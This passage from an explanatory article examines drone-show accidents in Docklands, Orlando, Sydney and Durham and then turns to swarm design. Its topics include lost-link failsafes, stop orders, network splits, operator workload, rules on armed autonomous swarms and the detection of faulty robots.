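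Suppose drones stand one metre apart and the software assigns each place in the first figure to the drone that should be directly below it. With a 5-metre error, it assigns each place to a drone five positions away from the correct one. Each drone follows its instructions exactly, so checking any single drone would not reveal a fault.

The pilot's settings also rotated the show by about 7 degrees. This matters more in larger shows, since a 7-degree turn moves a point 100 metres from the centre by 12 metres. According to WDBO, the misalignment brought the flight about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced the geofence's buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value, which left less room between the fence and the audience.

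FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy flew for less than a minute, climbed to 42 metres and hovered briefly. After detecting an impact, it came down, reached 106 kilometres an hour and crossed the geofence. Its last recorded speed was about 72 kilometres an hour.

At its top speed, the drone would have covered the 4-metre difference between the two fence settings in about a seventh of a second. A drone also keeps moving after its motors stop. If they cut out at a height of 20 metres while it is travelling sideways at 20 metres per second, it lands about 40 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. The distance between the fence and the public therefore matters more than a few metres' difference in the fence setting.

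The pilot lost control of 43 drones, according to FOX 35. (The NTSB's preliminary figures for recovered and sunken drones add up to about 48.) The pilot let the others finish the show because pausing it took several steps and landing the drones partway along their planned paths seemed more dangerous. They landed safely. As at Docklands, the fleet had no quick and safe way to land early.

The pilot had flown about 300 shows, but later said that another five or ten minutes with the checklist might have prevented the accident. The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. The company now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, an independent check of the settings and larger safety zones. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, suspended a licence over safety violations at the show.

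### Sydney: an unfinished investigation

On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay in Sydney for a show at the Vivid festival, and 89 of them crashed into the water or onto the ground. Nobody was hurt. The operator, Skymagic, attributes the accident to an unexpected change in radio frequency during the flight. According to the company's account in SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, the change made the positions of some drones less accurate, and these drones began failsafe landings. Others reached the geofence, shut down their motors and fell into the water. Skymagic had not seen the problem in tests, rehearsal or checks just before take-off.

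Skymagic has not explained how a radio problem affected the drones' positions. The drones may have relied on corrections sent by radio from the ground, as the Docklands drones did. Without corrections, position errors can increase from centimetres to several metres, more than the gap between drones in a tight formation.

According to a company statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the pilots sent a stop command that held the fleet in the air, assessed the problem and then activated the return mode for the unaffected drones. The statement says about 900 drones returned safely. It does not say whether they came back together or in groups, so it does not contradict the ATSB's warning about Docklands. The hold command was more useful in Sydney because most drones could still hold their position.

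Skymagic and the festival maintain that no drone left the safety area, but a harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* said that the drones looked well outside their flying zone and that one fell within metres of people.

Flight data should settle the question. The ATSB (2026) says its investigation, AO-2026-080, is still collecting evidence and is expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026. It has classified the accident under both ground collisions and data links, which is consistent with the operator's explanation but is not a finding.

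### One cause, many losses

| | Docklands | Orlando | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | Wind above the drones' limit | Wrong show centre and flight paths | Change in radio conditions, according to the operator |
| What linked the drones | Same wind, close spacing | Same show settings, crossing paths | Same radio environment |
| Drones lost | 427 of 500 | 43 to 48 of about 500 | 89 of about 1,000 |
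| What the failsafes did | Hold mode could not overcome the wind; the fence stopped motors | The fence did not keep a fast drone away from the audience | Some drones landed over water; the fence stopped the motors of others |
| What the operator could see | Hundreds of errors, and a wind reading that the crew did not know about | Uneven layers at take-off, then collisions | A problem with some drones after take-off |
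| What the operator did | Ordered a hold, then tried to recover drones one by one | Let the remaining drones finish | Ordered a hold, then a return |

The ATSB has not yet established what happened in Sydney, but the loss of 89 drones suggests a shared cause, because that many unrelated breakdowns are implausible. If each of 1,000 drones had an independent 1% chance of dropping out during a show, the operator would expect to lose about ten, and losing 89 would be practically impossible. A 9% chance would explain the figure, but then almost every show would have similar losses.

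In a very different accident, in Durham, England, on 29 March 2025, one drone in a fleet of 540 climbed to 196 metres and left its geofence, and its motors then cut out. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had given the drone a false position and height. In a scripted fleet, such a fault does not alter the other drones' paths, because they do not use the faulty drone's position. But the failsafe did not keep the faulty drone inside the safety area. The drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond an empty zone 60 metres wide.

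Stopping the motors is therefore safe only if the ground below is clear over a wide enough area. The Docklands operator allowed 24 metres for a drone at a height of 30 metres and 70 metres for one at 122 metres. Even 70 metres would not have been enough for the Durham drone, which came down about 110 metres from the edge of its flying area.

### Lessons for decentralised swarms

The Docklands accident was a common-cause failure, and with 1,000 drones the operator would probably have lost about twice as many. Decentralised control does not remove this risk, since the wind affects a drone in the same way whether a central computer or the drone itself computes its path.

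Decentralised control could help a swarm react sooner. The Docklands software calculated the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, but the pilot had to act on the result. In a decentralised swarm, each drone could apply a local rule, such as staying in the launch area if the wind is above the limit. Since gusts differ from place to place, some drones might stay while others left, so the swarm would also need a way to decide together.

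A quorum rule that kept the whole Docklands fleet near the launch site once 50 drones were out of position would have triggered in time, because the ground station had recorded 123 out of position before the fleet set off. The drones would still have had to land in wind above their limit, but not in the 18.5 metres per second that they met further out.

Drones that react to each other may also cope better with being blown off course. A scripted drone keeps flying towards a fixed point even if its neighbour is in the way. A flock can drift together and keep its gaps, but it needs much more room. The Budapest team's outdoor flock flew with 6 to 10 metres between drones, compared with 1.5 metres at Docklands. Reacting to neighbours also allows one drone's swerve to disturb others, which in these fleets could happen only through a collision. The accidents therefore cannot show whether a decentralised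 swarm would have lost more drones or fewer.

Failsafes raise the same problem in both kinds of group. Testing a return command on one drone does not show what happens when 400 drones return at once. Decentralised drones could avoid each other on the way home, but they would still crowd into the same small area. A fault that triggers the failsafe across the swarm may also remove what the failsafe needs. Holding position and returning both require enough thrust and an accurate position, so neither is reliable for any drone in the swarm after a loss of satellite positioning. Tests therefore need to trigger the failsafe in many drones together, under the conditions that would trigger it in practice.

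A wrong setting can misdirect a decentralised swarm as easily as a scripted fleet. In the five-drone field search, the operator enters the field's boundaries before take-off. If those boundaries are 18 metres off, as the Orlando show was, the drones space themselves correctly over the wrong strip of ground. Exchanging data with neighbours does not reveal the error, because all five drones have the same wrong boundaries. A second person who checks the settings against the site can catch the mistake, and so can a test flight with one drone.

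The operator of a decentralised swarm may find it harder to notice trouble. At Docklands, the ground station could report that a drone was 0.8 metres out of place because it had the planned position of every drone at each moment. A decentralised swarm has no such plan, so its operator needs other warning signs, such as the wind speed, the smallest gap between drones or the number of drones using full power, and an alarm for each. The Docklands crew had just over a minute between noticing the first 50 errors and getting the hold command through, and even with a plan on the screen they did not work out that the wind was the cause.

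## What happens when a swarm loses contact with its operator?

The Docklands pilot's hold command reached every connected drone, but a drone with a lost link, meaning its radio connection to the operator has failed, can't receive new commands. It follows an instruction chosen before take-off, usually to hold position, land on the spot, return to the launch site or continue the mission.

### Hold, land, return or continue

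Each choice can be right for a drone flying alone. In a swarm, the result also depends on how many drones make the same choice and whether the rest are still in contact:

| Choice | Why it can suit one drone | Danger if the whole swarm does it | Danger if only some drones do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The link may recover | All the batteries run down together | Working drones have to avoid the hovering ones, or stay behind with them |
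| Land | The flight ends quickly | Drones come down on water, on roads or on each other | Landed drones may stop relaying messages |
| Return | The crew has cleared the landing site | All the drones converge on one small area | Returning drones cross the paths of working ones |
| Continue | The drone finishes a harmless task | Nobody can stop the swarm | Part of the swarm follows an old order |

Hovering in place after losing contact may only delay crowding at the landing site. Suppose 20 drones lose contact with 12 minutes of battery left. The flight home takes four minutes, and they should arrive with two minutes in reserve, so they can hover for six minutes before they all have to leave at once. If the site can take one landing every 10 seconds, 13 drones land within the two minutes and the other seven run out of battery in the queue. If the drones instead leave 10 seconds apart, each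 can land on arrival, but the first has to leave after less than three minutes of hovering.

A drone that lands after losing contact can cut off others. Suppose five drones form a chain leading away from the operator, and each passes messages on to the next. Drone 3's radio weakens, so it misses the operator's messages and lands. Drones 4 and 5 then lose their relay and land too, although their own radios work.

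Drones that steer by each other also have problems when they make different choices. In the five-drone field search, drone 3 keeps level with drones 2 and 4. If those two lose contact with the operator and hold position, drone 3 stops too, even though it is still in contact and has orders to go on.

Unlike a lone drone, a swarm member that loses its direct link to the operator may still receive the operator's messages through a neighbour. It therefore makes sense to start a failsafe only when no neighbour has had recent contact with the operator either.

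### How a stop order travels

If the operator can still reach one drone, a stop order can spread from it to the others by a method called flooding. That drone repeats the order to its neighbours, each of them repeats it in turn, and every drone ignores copies of an order it already has.

Suppose an order has to cross ten radio links in a row, and each message has a 90% chance of arriving. The order reaches the last drone only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if each drone sends it once, but 99% of the time if each sends it three times. At ten transmissions a second, crossing all ten links may then take up to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres. Most swarms have several routes between two drones, which improves the odds, but the repeated messages also take up radio capacity.

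Drones that stop as soon as the order arrives may run into each other. Suppose they fly in a line at 10 metres per second, 8 metres apart, and a follower receives the order one second after the drone ahead. If the drone ahead stops almost on the spot, the follower covers 10 metres before it begins to brake, so only the separation rule can prevent a collision. An order to stop at a set time, say five seconds later, avoids this problem if the drones' clocks agree and the order reaches all of them in time.

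Each order also needs a number. Suppose order 7 was "search the field" and order 8 is "stop". A drone that was behind a hill when order 8 was sent comes back into range, still broadcasting order 7. Without numbers, its neighbours might take the old order for a new one and start searching again. If orders are numbered, the drones can tell that order 8 is newer, so the neighbours keep to it and the returning drone adopts it. The drones also have to verify that an order comes from their operator, since otherwise anyone with a suitable transmitter could ground the swarm.

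If 97 of 100 drones confirm an order to stop, the operator can't be sure that the other three have stopped. They may have crashed, they may have stopped but failed to reply, or they may still be carrying out their task.

### When the network splits

If the radio network splits in two, an order sent to one group of drones doesn't reach the other. Neither group can tell whether the missing drones have crashed or are just out of range.

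Suppose ten drones are delivering medical supplies when a ridge separates them into two groups of five. Each group treats the other five as lost and reassigns their deliveries among its own drones by auction, so both groups may send a drone to the same destination. Duplicating a search wastes time, a second delivery may waste scarce medicine, and spraying the same strip of crop twice would double the dose. Drones from the two groups may also meet at a destination without having exchanged positions on the way.

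Separated groups can be kept from taking over the same task by a rule that a group may take over tasks only if it contains a majority of the original swarm. If a swarm of ten drones splits in two, only one group can have six or more members. However, if it splits into two groups of five, neither has a majority and no tasks are taken over. Electing a temporary leader does not prevent duplication by itself, because each group can elect its own.

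Missing the withdrawal of an order is more dangerous than duplicating a task. Suppose people walk into a field that a swarm is spraying, and the operator calls the drones off. The drones still in contact stop, but a group cut off behind a ridge does not receive the message and keeps spraying. Letting the larger group decide does not prevent this, because the cut-off group may be the larger one.

### Permissions that expire

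To limit this danger, the operator can give a permission that expires unless renewed. A drone that loses contact stops the task when its permission runs out. The difficulty is choosing how long the permission should last.

Suppose the spraying drones fly at 5 metres per second. The operator's station sends a renewal every 5 seconds, or 720 an hour, and each has a 20% chance of getting lost. A 10-second permission expires when a drone misses two renewals in a row, and a 20-second one when it misses four. If p is the chance of losing a message and k the number of consecutive losses that end the permission, the expected number of needless stops per hour is

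720(1 − p)pᵏ

| Permission lasts | Renewals missed | Needless stops per drone per hour | Longest distance sprayed after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2 | 23 | 50 m |
| 20 s | 4 | 0.9 | 100 m |
| 30 s | 6 | 0.04 | 150 m |
| 60 s | 12 | 0.000002 | 300 m |

If drones stopped after 10 seconds without contact, they would hardly get any work done. With a 30-second limit, a swarm of twenty would have about three needless stops in four hours, which seems acceptable. With a 60-second limit, such stops practically disappear, but a cut-off drone can spray for twice as long after the operator has called it off as it could with the 30-second limit.

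These figures assume that messages get lost independently, but a hill or a jammer blocks many in a row. If a hill blocks the radio for 45 seconds, the 30-second permission of every drone behind it expires. No permission length can both outlast long interruptions and prevent drones from following old orders for long. To keep spraying through ten minutes of jamming, for example, a drone would need a permission of more than ten minutes, and it could then spray for 3 kilometres after the operator withdrew that permission.

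Designers can reduce the conflict by giving each action its own time-limited permission, with shorter limits for actions that can do more harm. A drone might have permission to fly for an hour but to spray for only 30 seconds at a time. When its permission to spray expires, the drone closes its nozzle, keeps clear of its neighbours and waits for contact.

The permission's time limit has to run from when the operator issues it. If each drone counted 30 seconds from when it received a copy, two cut-off drones could keep renewing each other's permission indefinitely. But counting from the time of issue means all the drones in a cut-off group lose their permission at once. If their failsafe is to return, they all set off together, so the swarm still needs staggered departures.

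Expiry can also prevent duplicate deliveries. Suppose drone 3 has the right to deliver a parcel until 12:10 and the network splits at 12:08. Drone 3 must stop at 12:10 if it hasn't received a renewal, and the other group must wait until just after 12:10 before reassigning the task. This delays reassignment by about two minutes but keeps two drones from holding the same task. The method fails if drone 3 has a faulty clock, or if it delivers the parcel at 12:09 and can't report it.

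### One person and a hundred vehicles

An operator in contact with every drone may still be too busy to notice a problem. The best evidence on workload comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that tested swarms of ground and air vehicles at army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the final field exercise, in which one trained commander directed their team's swarm.

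According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commander chose a "play", a prepared manoeuvre for a group of vehicles, and could make small adjustments to it, but did not steer individual vehicles. During the exercises the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise they also wore sensors that recorded physical signs of strain.

Adams and colleagues combined five components of workload into one estimate. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that each overload lasted only a few minutes. IEEE Spectrum puts overload at 3% of the time in one particularly demanding multi-day experiment. Overload can be frequent and still total 3% if each peak is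 short. But a swarm can do a lot in a few minutes, so the operator may not react in time if something goes wrong during a peak.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field exercise in which another OFFSET team tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. The project had tested its system at five urban training ranges over four years.

These results show that one person can start and adjust the work of a hundred vehicles, but they don't show that the same person could check a hundred decisions. Suppose each drone asks for approval once every ten minutes and a careful answer takes ten seconds. Sixty drones would take up all of the operator's time, and a hundred would create 1,000 seconds of work every 600 seconds. The operator would have to leave some requests unanswered or approve them without checking them properly. A lost link makes this worse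 if requests pile up and all arrive when contact returns.

Some methods need less of the operator's attention. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes one in which the operator marks important areas on a tablet and the drones work out how to divide their time among them. In the worst case, the swarm covers the area as well as a single drone would. The operator can therefore look away for a while, and a brief loss of contact matters less. The method's developers, who took it to an earlier OFFSET exercise, had not yet measured how much mental effort it saves.

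### Why an early correction can make things worse

A swarm often looks wrong while it is still settling. In the earlier consensus example, the three drones had headings of 10, 40 and 70 degrees after the first update and were converging on 40. Suppose the operator wants them to fly at 40 degrees, notices that drone 3 is 30 degrees off, and immediately turns it to 40.

The headings are now 10, 40 and 40. Consensus updates keep their total constant, but the operator's correction to drone 3 reduced it from 120 to 90. The group will therefore settle at 30 degrees instead of 40, even though the correction was right for drone 3. If the operator had waited for ten updates, drone 3 would have been only 0.8 degrees off, and resetting it to 40 would have moved the group by less than 0.3 degrees.

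This effect is called neglect benevolence, because leaving the swarm alone for a time improves the result. It matters especially when the operator regains contact after a lost link. The swarm has been reacting to obstacles or missing members and looks disordered, so the operator is tempted to intervene at once. If the positions on the screen are a few seconds old, the operator may even correct an error that no longer exists.

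Waiting is wrong if a fault, such as the stuck heading described earlier, is causing the disagreement. The operator therefore needs to know how long a healthy swarm takes to settle. Under the rule in the example, the disagreement shrinks by a third with each update after the first, so a drone that stays 50 degrees off for several updates has a fault.

### What armed swarms do in 2026

The armed systems in use are small, and most public information about them comes from their makers. The Straits Times describes Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering. Its drones navigate on their own to an area the operator has chosen and circle there, staying in radio contact, until ordered to strike targets the operator has identified. A Ukrainian operator praised the system for stopping massed Russian assaults. A user's account carries more weight than advertising, but it isn't a measurement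 of how well the system works.

Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout, two bombers and one operator. The operator uses the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attack automatically. Swarmer says it has used up to 25 drones in tests. Auterion, which makes drone software, has demonstrated a swarm of five drones. A demonstration can show that the parts work together, but it gives little evidence of how they would cope with enemy jamming.

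Pasika and Swarmer need different failsafes for a lost link. A Pasika drone that loses contact while circling has no target yet, so it can hold, land or return like an unarmed drone. Swarmer's bombers attack without further steering once the scout has found a target, so losing the operator at that point may not stop them. Their failsafe also has to cover whether the attack goes ahead.

Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which mark their order in an attack queue. The first drone attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next most important, and so on. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over the first one's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the queue by mistake and mislead the drones behind it. In a queue of five, if each of the four followers has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor in view, all four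 do so only 66% of the time. A lost sightline near the front can affect the whole queue, and the drones may then attack the wrong targets even though their weapons and engines work.

Drones can also choose targets without belonging to a swarm. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which one drone used a human-drawn map to select a target and bomb it, with a pilot standing by.

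None of this shows that large autonomous swarms are being used in combat. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine, says in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* that the technology still falls short of its promise. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, say that some armed drones have already struck targets independently but are not yet in wide use. More exact claims are difficult because public information often does not reveal how far a human took part in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

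### How much harm before a human can step in?

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre argues that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on how much harm it can do before a human can correct it, as well as on how likely it is to fail. A weapon that rarely fails but can keep attacking for an hour may be more dangerous than one that fails more often but can fire only once.

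Identical drones make this problem worse. Suppose 50 people each fly one armed drone, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. The average is half a wrong attack per mission. If the mistakes are independent, five or more happen in about one mission in 7,000. Now suppose one program flies all 50 drones and has a 1% chance per mission of meeting conditions in which it misjudges every target. The average is still half a wrong attack per mission, but in one mission in 100, all 50 drones attack the wrong targets.

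The speed of the attacks determines how many of these errors a human can prevent. If the drones attack two minutes apart and the operator needs five minutes to notice the first mistake and stop the rest, three wrong attacks take place. If all 50 attack within a few seconds, the operator can't prevent any of them. If the link is lost, the operator can't intervene however slowly the drones attack, so only limits set beforehand can reduce the harm, such as the size of the area, the duration of the permission and the number of weapons.

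Armed forces have a serious reason to accept some of this risk. If a swarm stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. In Losey (2023), *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, Andrew Metrick of the US think tank Center for a New American Security advises forces to assume that their communications will fail in places. Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could use force more precisely. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting for the UN weapons conference that such weapons could significantly reduce negative effects under the laws of war.

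Jamming is a good reason to build drones that can navigate, avoid collisions and divide up work without an operator. It is a weaker reason to let them choose whom or what to attack, because a swarm that loses contact could be limited to targets a person had already approved. It would then miss targets that appear later, and attacking those may be the reason for sending it.

An approved target can change before the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is back in civilian use when it is hit. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also proposes banning autonomous attacks on people, because a weapon may not recognise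 someone who is wounded or surrendering. Greater precision does not solve this problem, because a drone can hit exactly what it aims at even when that is the wrong target.

### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected, and the original 2012 version barred such weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing their own targets after losing contact.

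Part 107, the US rules for small drones, allows a person to pilot only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. The pilot must also ensure that the drone would not unduly endanger anyone if it went out of control. European Union product rules require some classes of drone to recover a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. Both safety requirements apply to each drone separately, so an operator could meet them for every aircraft and still end up with twenty drones queuing to land.

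No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to their use. UN talks on them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) produced a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), in December 2025. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention in those tasks, even if a human has set the target's characteristics in advance.

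The draft contains several measures that matter when a swarm loses its link. States should limit the duration, area and number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself, and prevent it from significantly changing its mission without a human. They should also make sure that people can deactivate it in good time, "and/or" that it can deactivate or destroy itself. Only the second option works without a link, for example by having the weapon deactivate itself when its permission expires.

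For a swarm, the limit on the number of attacks must specify whether it applies to each drone or to the whole swarm. If each of 50 drones may attack once, the swarm may attack 50 times. A limit of ten for the whole swarm is safer, but if the network splits, two groups that keep separate counts could carry out ten attacks each. One way to keep the total within ten however the network splits is to give ten particular drones permission for one attack each before take-off.

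A later draft kept similar measures, including the ability to deactivate a weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The experts agreed on a final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after the United States and Russia insisted on changes. The report still calls for human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. For swarms, the omission of predictability and reliability matters most, because an operator who has lost contact has nothing else to rely on.

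States also disagree about what human control means. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean report from the talks, describes an argument about whether the text should put "human judgment" or "control" first. Egypt warned that putting control first might let states treat a technical safety device as sufficient. The final text puts control first, but an added sentence obliges humans to judge which measures the law requires and to carry them out. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, Türkiye says it understands the text not to demand constant direct human control. Under that reading, a swarm could continue an attack after losing contact if a person had authorised the mission beforehand.

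The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without deciding to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding agreement.

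## How can a swarm contain a faulty drone?

If a drone develops a fault while its operator is busy or out of contact, the other drones have to limit the damage themselves. They need to detect the fault, identify the faulty drone, reduce its influence and take over its share of the task. A mistake can do more harm than the fault, for example if the swarm sends a healthy drone home and keeps the faulty one.

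Drone 2 in the five-drone field search is a hard case. Its satellite receiver places it ten metres too far to the right, so it flies ten metres too far to the left, and all the reported positions look correct. Suppose the drones can also measure the distance to their neighbours, for instance by timing radio signals:

| Pair | Reported gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drones 1 and 2 | 40 m | 30 m |
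| Drones 2 and 3 | 40 m | 50 m |
| Drones 3 and 4 | 40 m | 40 m |
| Drones 4 and 5 | 40 m | 40 m |

The mismatch between drones 1 and 2 could come from a fault in either one. But drone 2 is the only drone in both mismatched pairs, so if just one drone has a fault, it must be drone 2. Its neighbours can then steer by the measured distances instead of its messages, and drone 2 can move ten metres to the right to close the gap in the search.

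### Self-checks and checks by neighbours

A drone has the best information about the state of its own hardware, such as the current in each motor, and can act on it fastest. A motor fault can make a drone uncontrollable in about a tenth of a second, which leaves no time to exchange messages with neighbours. Other faults have no effect that neighbours could observe. For example, Drone 4's dead camera did not change how the drone flew.

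Self-checks fail if the fault also disables the part that does the checking. For example, a drone that has lost all power cannot report the failure. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, adds that a faulty robot may be unable or unwilling to identify itself as faulty. Neighbouring drones can detect such faults instead.

The simplest check is for each robot to monitor a regular signal from its neighbours. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes robots that flash lights in step, so that their neighbours notice when one stops flashing. This detects robots that have failed completely, which were the least harmful kind in the experiments with ground robots, but it misses a robot whose motors have failed while its light still works. In another method, a robot simulates what its neighbour should be doing and compares the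 result with what the neighbour does. This can reveal a partial failure, but only if the simulation is accurate, which is difficult for drones in gusty wind.

### Comparing a drone with the group

A swarm can do without an accurate model by treating whatever most of its members do as normal. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) tested this with 20 simulated wheeled robots. Each robot recorded six yes-or-no features of every neighbour within a metre, such as whether the neighbour was moving or had other robots close to it. An algorithm modelled on the immune system accepted common combinations of features and flagged rare ones.

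A robot judged a neighbour abnormal if the algorithm had flagged that neighbour for most of the last nine seconds. The robots then spent one second voting. Once a robot had collected more than five votes about a neighbour, it passed the result to the rest of the swarm.

Tarapore and colleagues gave one robot a fault and measured how much of the time the swarm correctly identified it. These are the averages for four tasks in which all the robots did the same thing, such as flocking:

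| Fault | Share of time identified |
|---|---|
| Stopped wheels, or obstacle sensors with maximum or random readings | 89% |
| Obstacle sensors stuck at zero | 55% |
| Random errors in the sensor that locates other robots | 32% |

Some of the missed faults were harmless because the robots were not using the broken sensor. Others stayed hidden because healthy robots compensated for them. When a robot could not detect obstacles, its neighbours moved out of its way, so its behaviour looked normal. The fault would matter if the robot met an obstacle that could not move.

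The swarm wrongly judged each healthy robot to be faulty 1% to 3% of the time. Because healthy robots greatly outnumber faulty ones, even this low rate can produce a large share of false alarms. If one robot in 20 has a wheel fault and the swarm identifies it 89% of the time, while misjudging each of the other 19 for 2% of the time, about 30% of the robots it classes as faulty at any moment are healthy. Some false alarms came from behaviour that was unusual but harmless. In two flocking runs, up to five healthy robots took between 40 seconds and two minutes to find the flock, and the others classed them as abnormal.

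Detection was also slow, taking 51 seconds on average when the robots' clocks agreed and 127 seconds when they did not. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would cover about 250 metres in the shorter time, so this method suits faults that do damage gradually. A longer observation period reduces false alarms but delays detection further.

Requiring more than five votes to classify a robot as faulty keeps up to five faulty robots from misclassifying a healthy one by themselves. The five drones in the field search could not cast that many votes, so they would need a lower threshold, which would give each faulty drone more influence over the result.

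*Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) reports a later test in which seven real robots could reliably detect hardware faults in one another during three different tasks. These were ground robots too, whereas drones move faster, and wind can make a healthy drone's flight look abnormal.

### Detecting wear before it causes a failure

Many faults develop gradually, as dust collects in a motor or a bearing wears out. If the swarm detects such a fault early enough, the drone can still fly home for maintenance. A worn motor draws more power before it slows down, and O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) used this warning sign in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*. They simulated five robots digging a tunnel. Each robot monitored its own power use and returned for maintenance when the median of 50 readings exceeded a limit.

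In ten runs without this check, nine of the 50 robots ran out of power and were stranded, compared with none when the check was used. However, the swarm used almost twice as much power as one without wear, partly because the worn robots kept working. The check also missed wear in parts that the robots seldom used. They rarely dug, so they collected few readings from the digging motor and detected its wear late. A drone has the same problem with a parachute or a spare radio, which it would have to test on purpose.

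O'Keeffe's 2024 method compares each robot with the others instead of with a fixed limit. A robot stores samples of its speed, turning and power use, and gives each sample a suspicion score x. The score changes at the rate

ẋ = c[m₀(1 + k₃y) − k₁Σⱼmⱼ] − k₂

Here m₀ measures how closely the sample matches the robot's own recent behaviour, and mⱼ how closely it matches that of robot j. The term y measures the sample's similarity to known faults, and c is a scaling factor. For motors, k₁ is 0.24, k₂ is 0.3 and k₃ is 1.2. A score above 1 counts as a fault.

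Suppose a worn motor produces a pattern that matches no known fault, so y is 0. If one other robot behaves identically, the bracket is m₀(1 − 0.24) = 0.76m₀, and the score can rise. If five others do, the bracket is m₀(1 − 1.2) = −0.2m₀, and the score falls. The method therefore treats a fault as normal once enough robots share it, unless the robots already have a record of that fault.

*Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* reports tests with ten simulated robots whose condition ranged from 1 (perfect) to 0. The robots were meant to go for maintenance at 0.75, close to the value at which the swarm collected the most items. Worn motors typically fell to between 0.4 and 0.6 before the robots detected them, which was still above the 0.3 at which some robots could no longer get home. While a motor was below 0.75, the method reported a fault 64% to 86% of the time, depending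 on the version of the method and the condition of the other robots. The median false-alarm rate was zero, but false alarms increased when six or more robots were wearing out at once, because the few healthy robots then differed from the majority and looked faulty.

### What exclusion costs

Once a swarm has identified a faulty drone, the mildest response is for neighbouring drones to ignore its messages when steering. They still have to avoid hitting it, so they need to track it with their own sensors. They can also tell it to land where it is or return home.

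O'Keeffe compared the last two options in the item-collecting simulations described earlier, with every robot gradually wearing out. In an open arena where every robot knew its position, swarms that used the suspicion score and sent worn robots home for maintenance collected 64% to 137% more items than swarms that shut them down on the spot and started replacements from the base. Part of the difference arose because the score often triggered early, while a robot could still do useful work. A perfectly timed shutdown did about as well as sending robots home in most cases, although it meant abandoning the hardware.

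In the same arena, groups of 10 and 20 robots that relied on each other to find their position also gained from sending robots home, by 109% and 209% respectively. But a group of five collected 60% less than the swarm that shut robots down, because each departure weakened a chain of contacts that was already too short. A faulty drone that relays messages for others may therefore need to stay until another drone has taken its place.

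Excluding a healthy drone has these drawbacks and no benefit. If a detector wrongly excluded each drone once in every ten flying hours, a swarm of 20 would lose an average of one healthy drone per half-hour flight. The swarm could readmit a drone after a period of normal behaviour, but an intermittent fault may return soon after.

### Ignoring the most extreme values

Drones can also limit a faulty neighbour's influence without identifying it. In ordinary consensus, a single drone stuck at one heading eventually draws all the others to it. Under the W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) rule, each drone discards its neighbours' most extreme headings before averaging the rest. This prevents the problem if few enough drones are faulty and the healthy ones have enough links between them.

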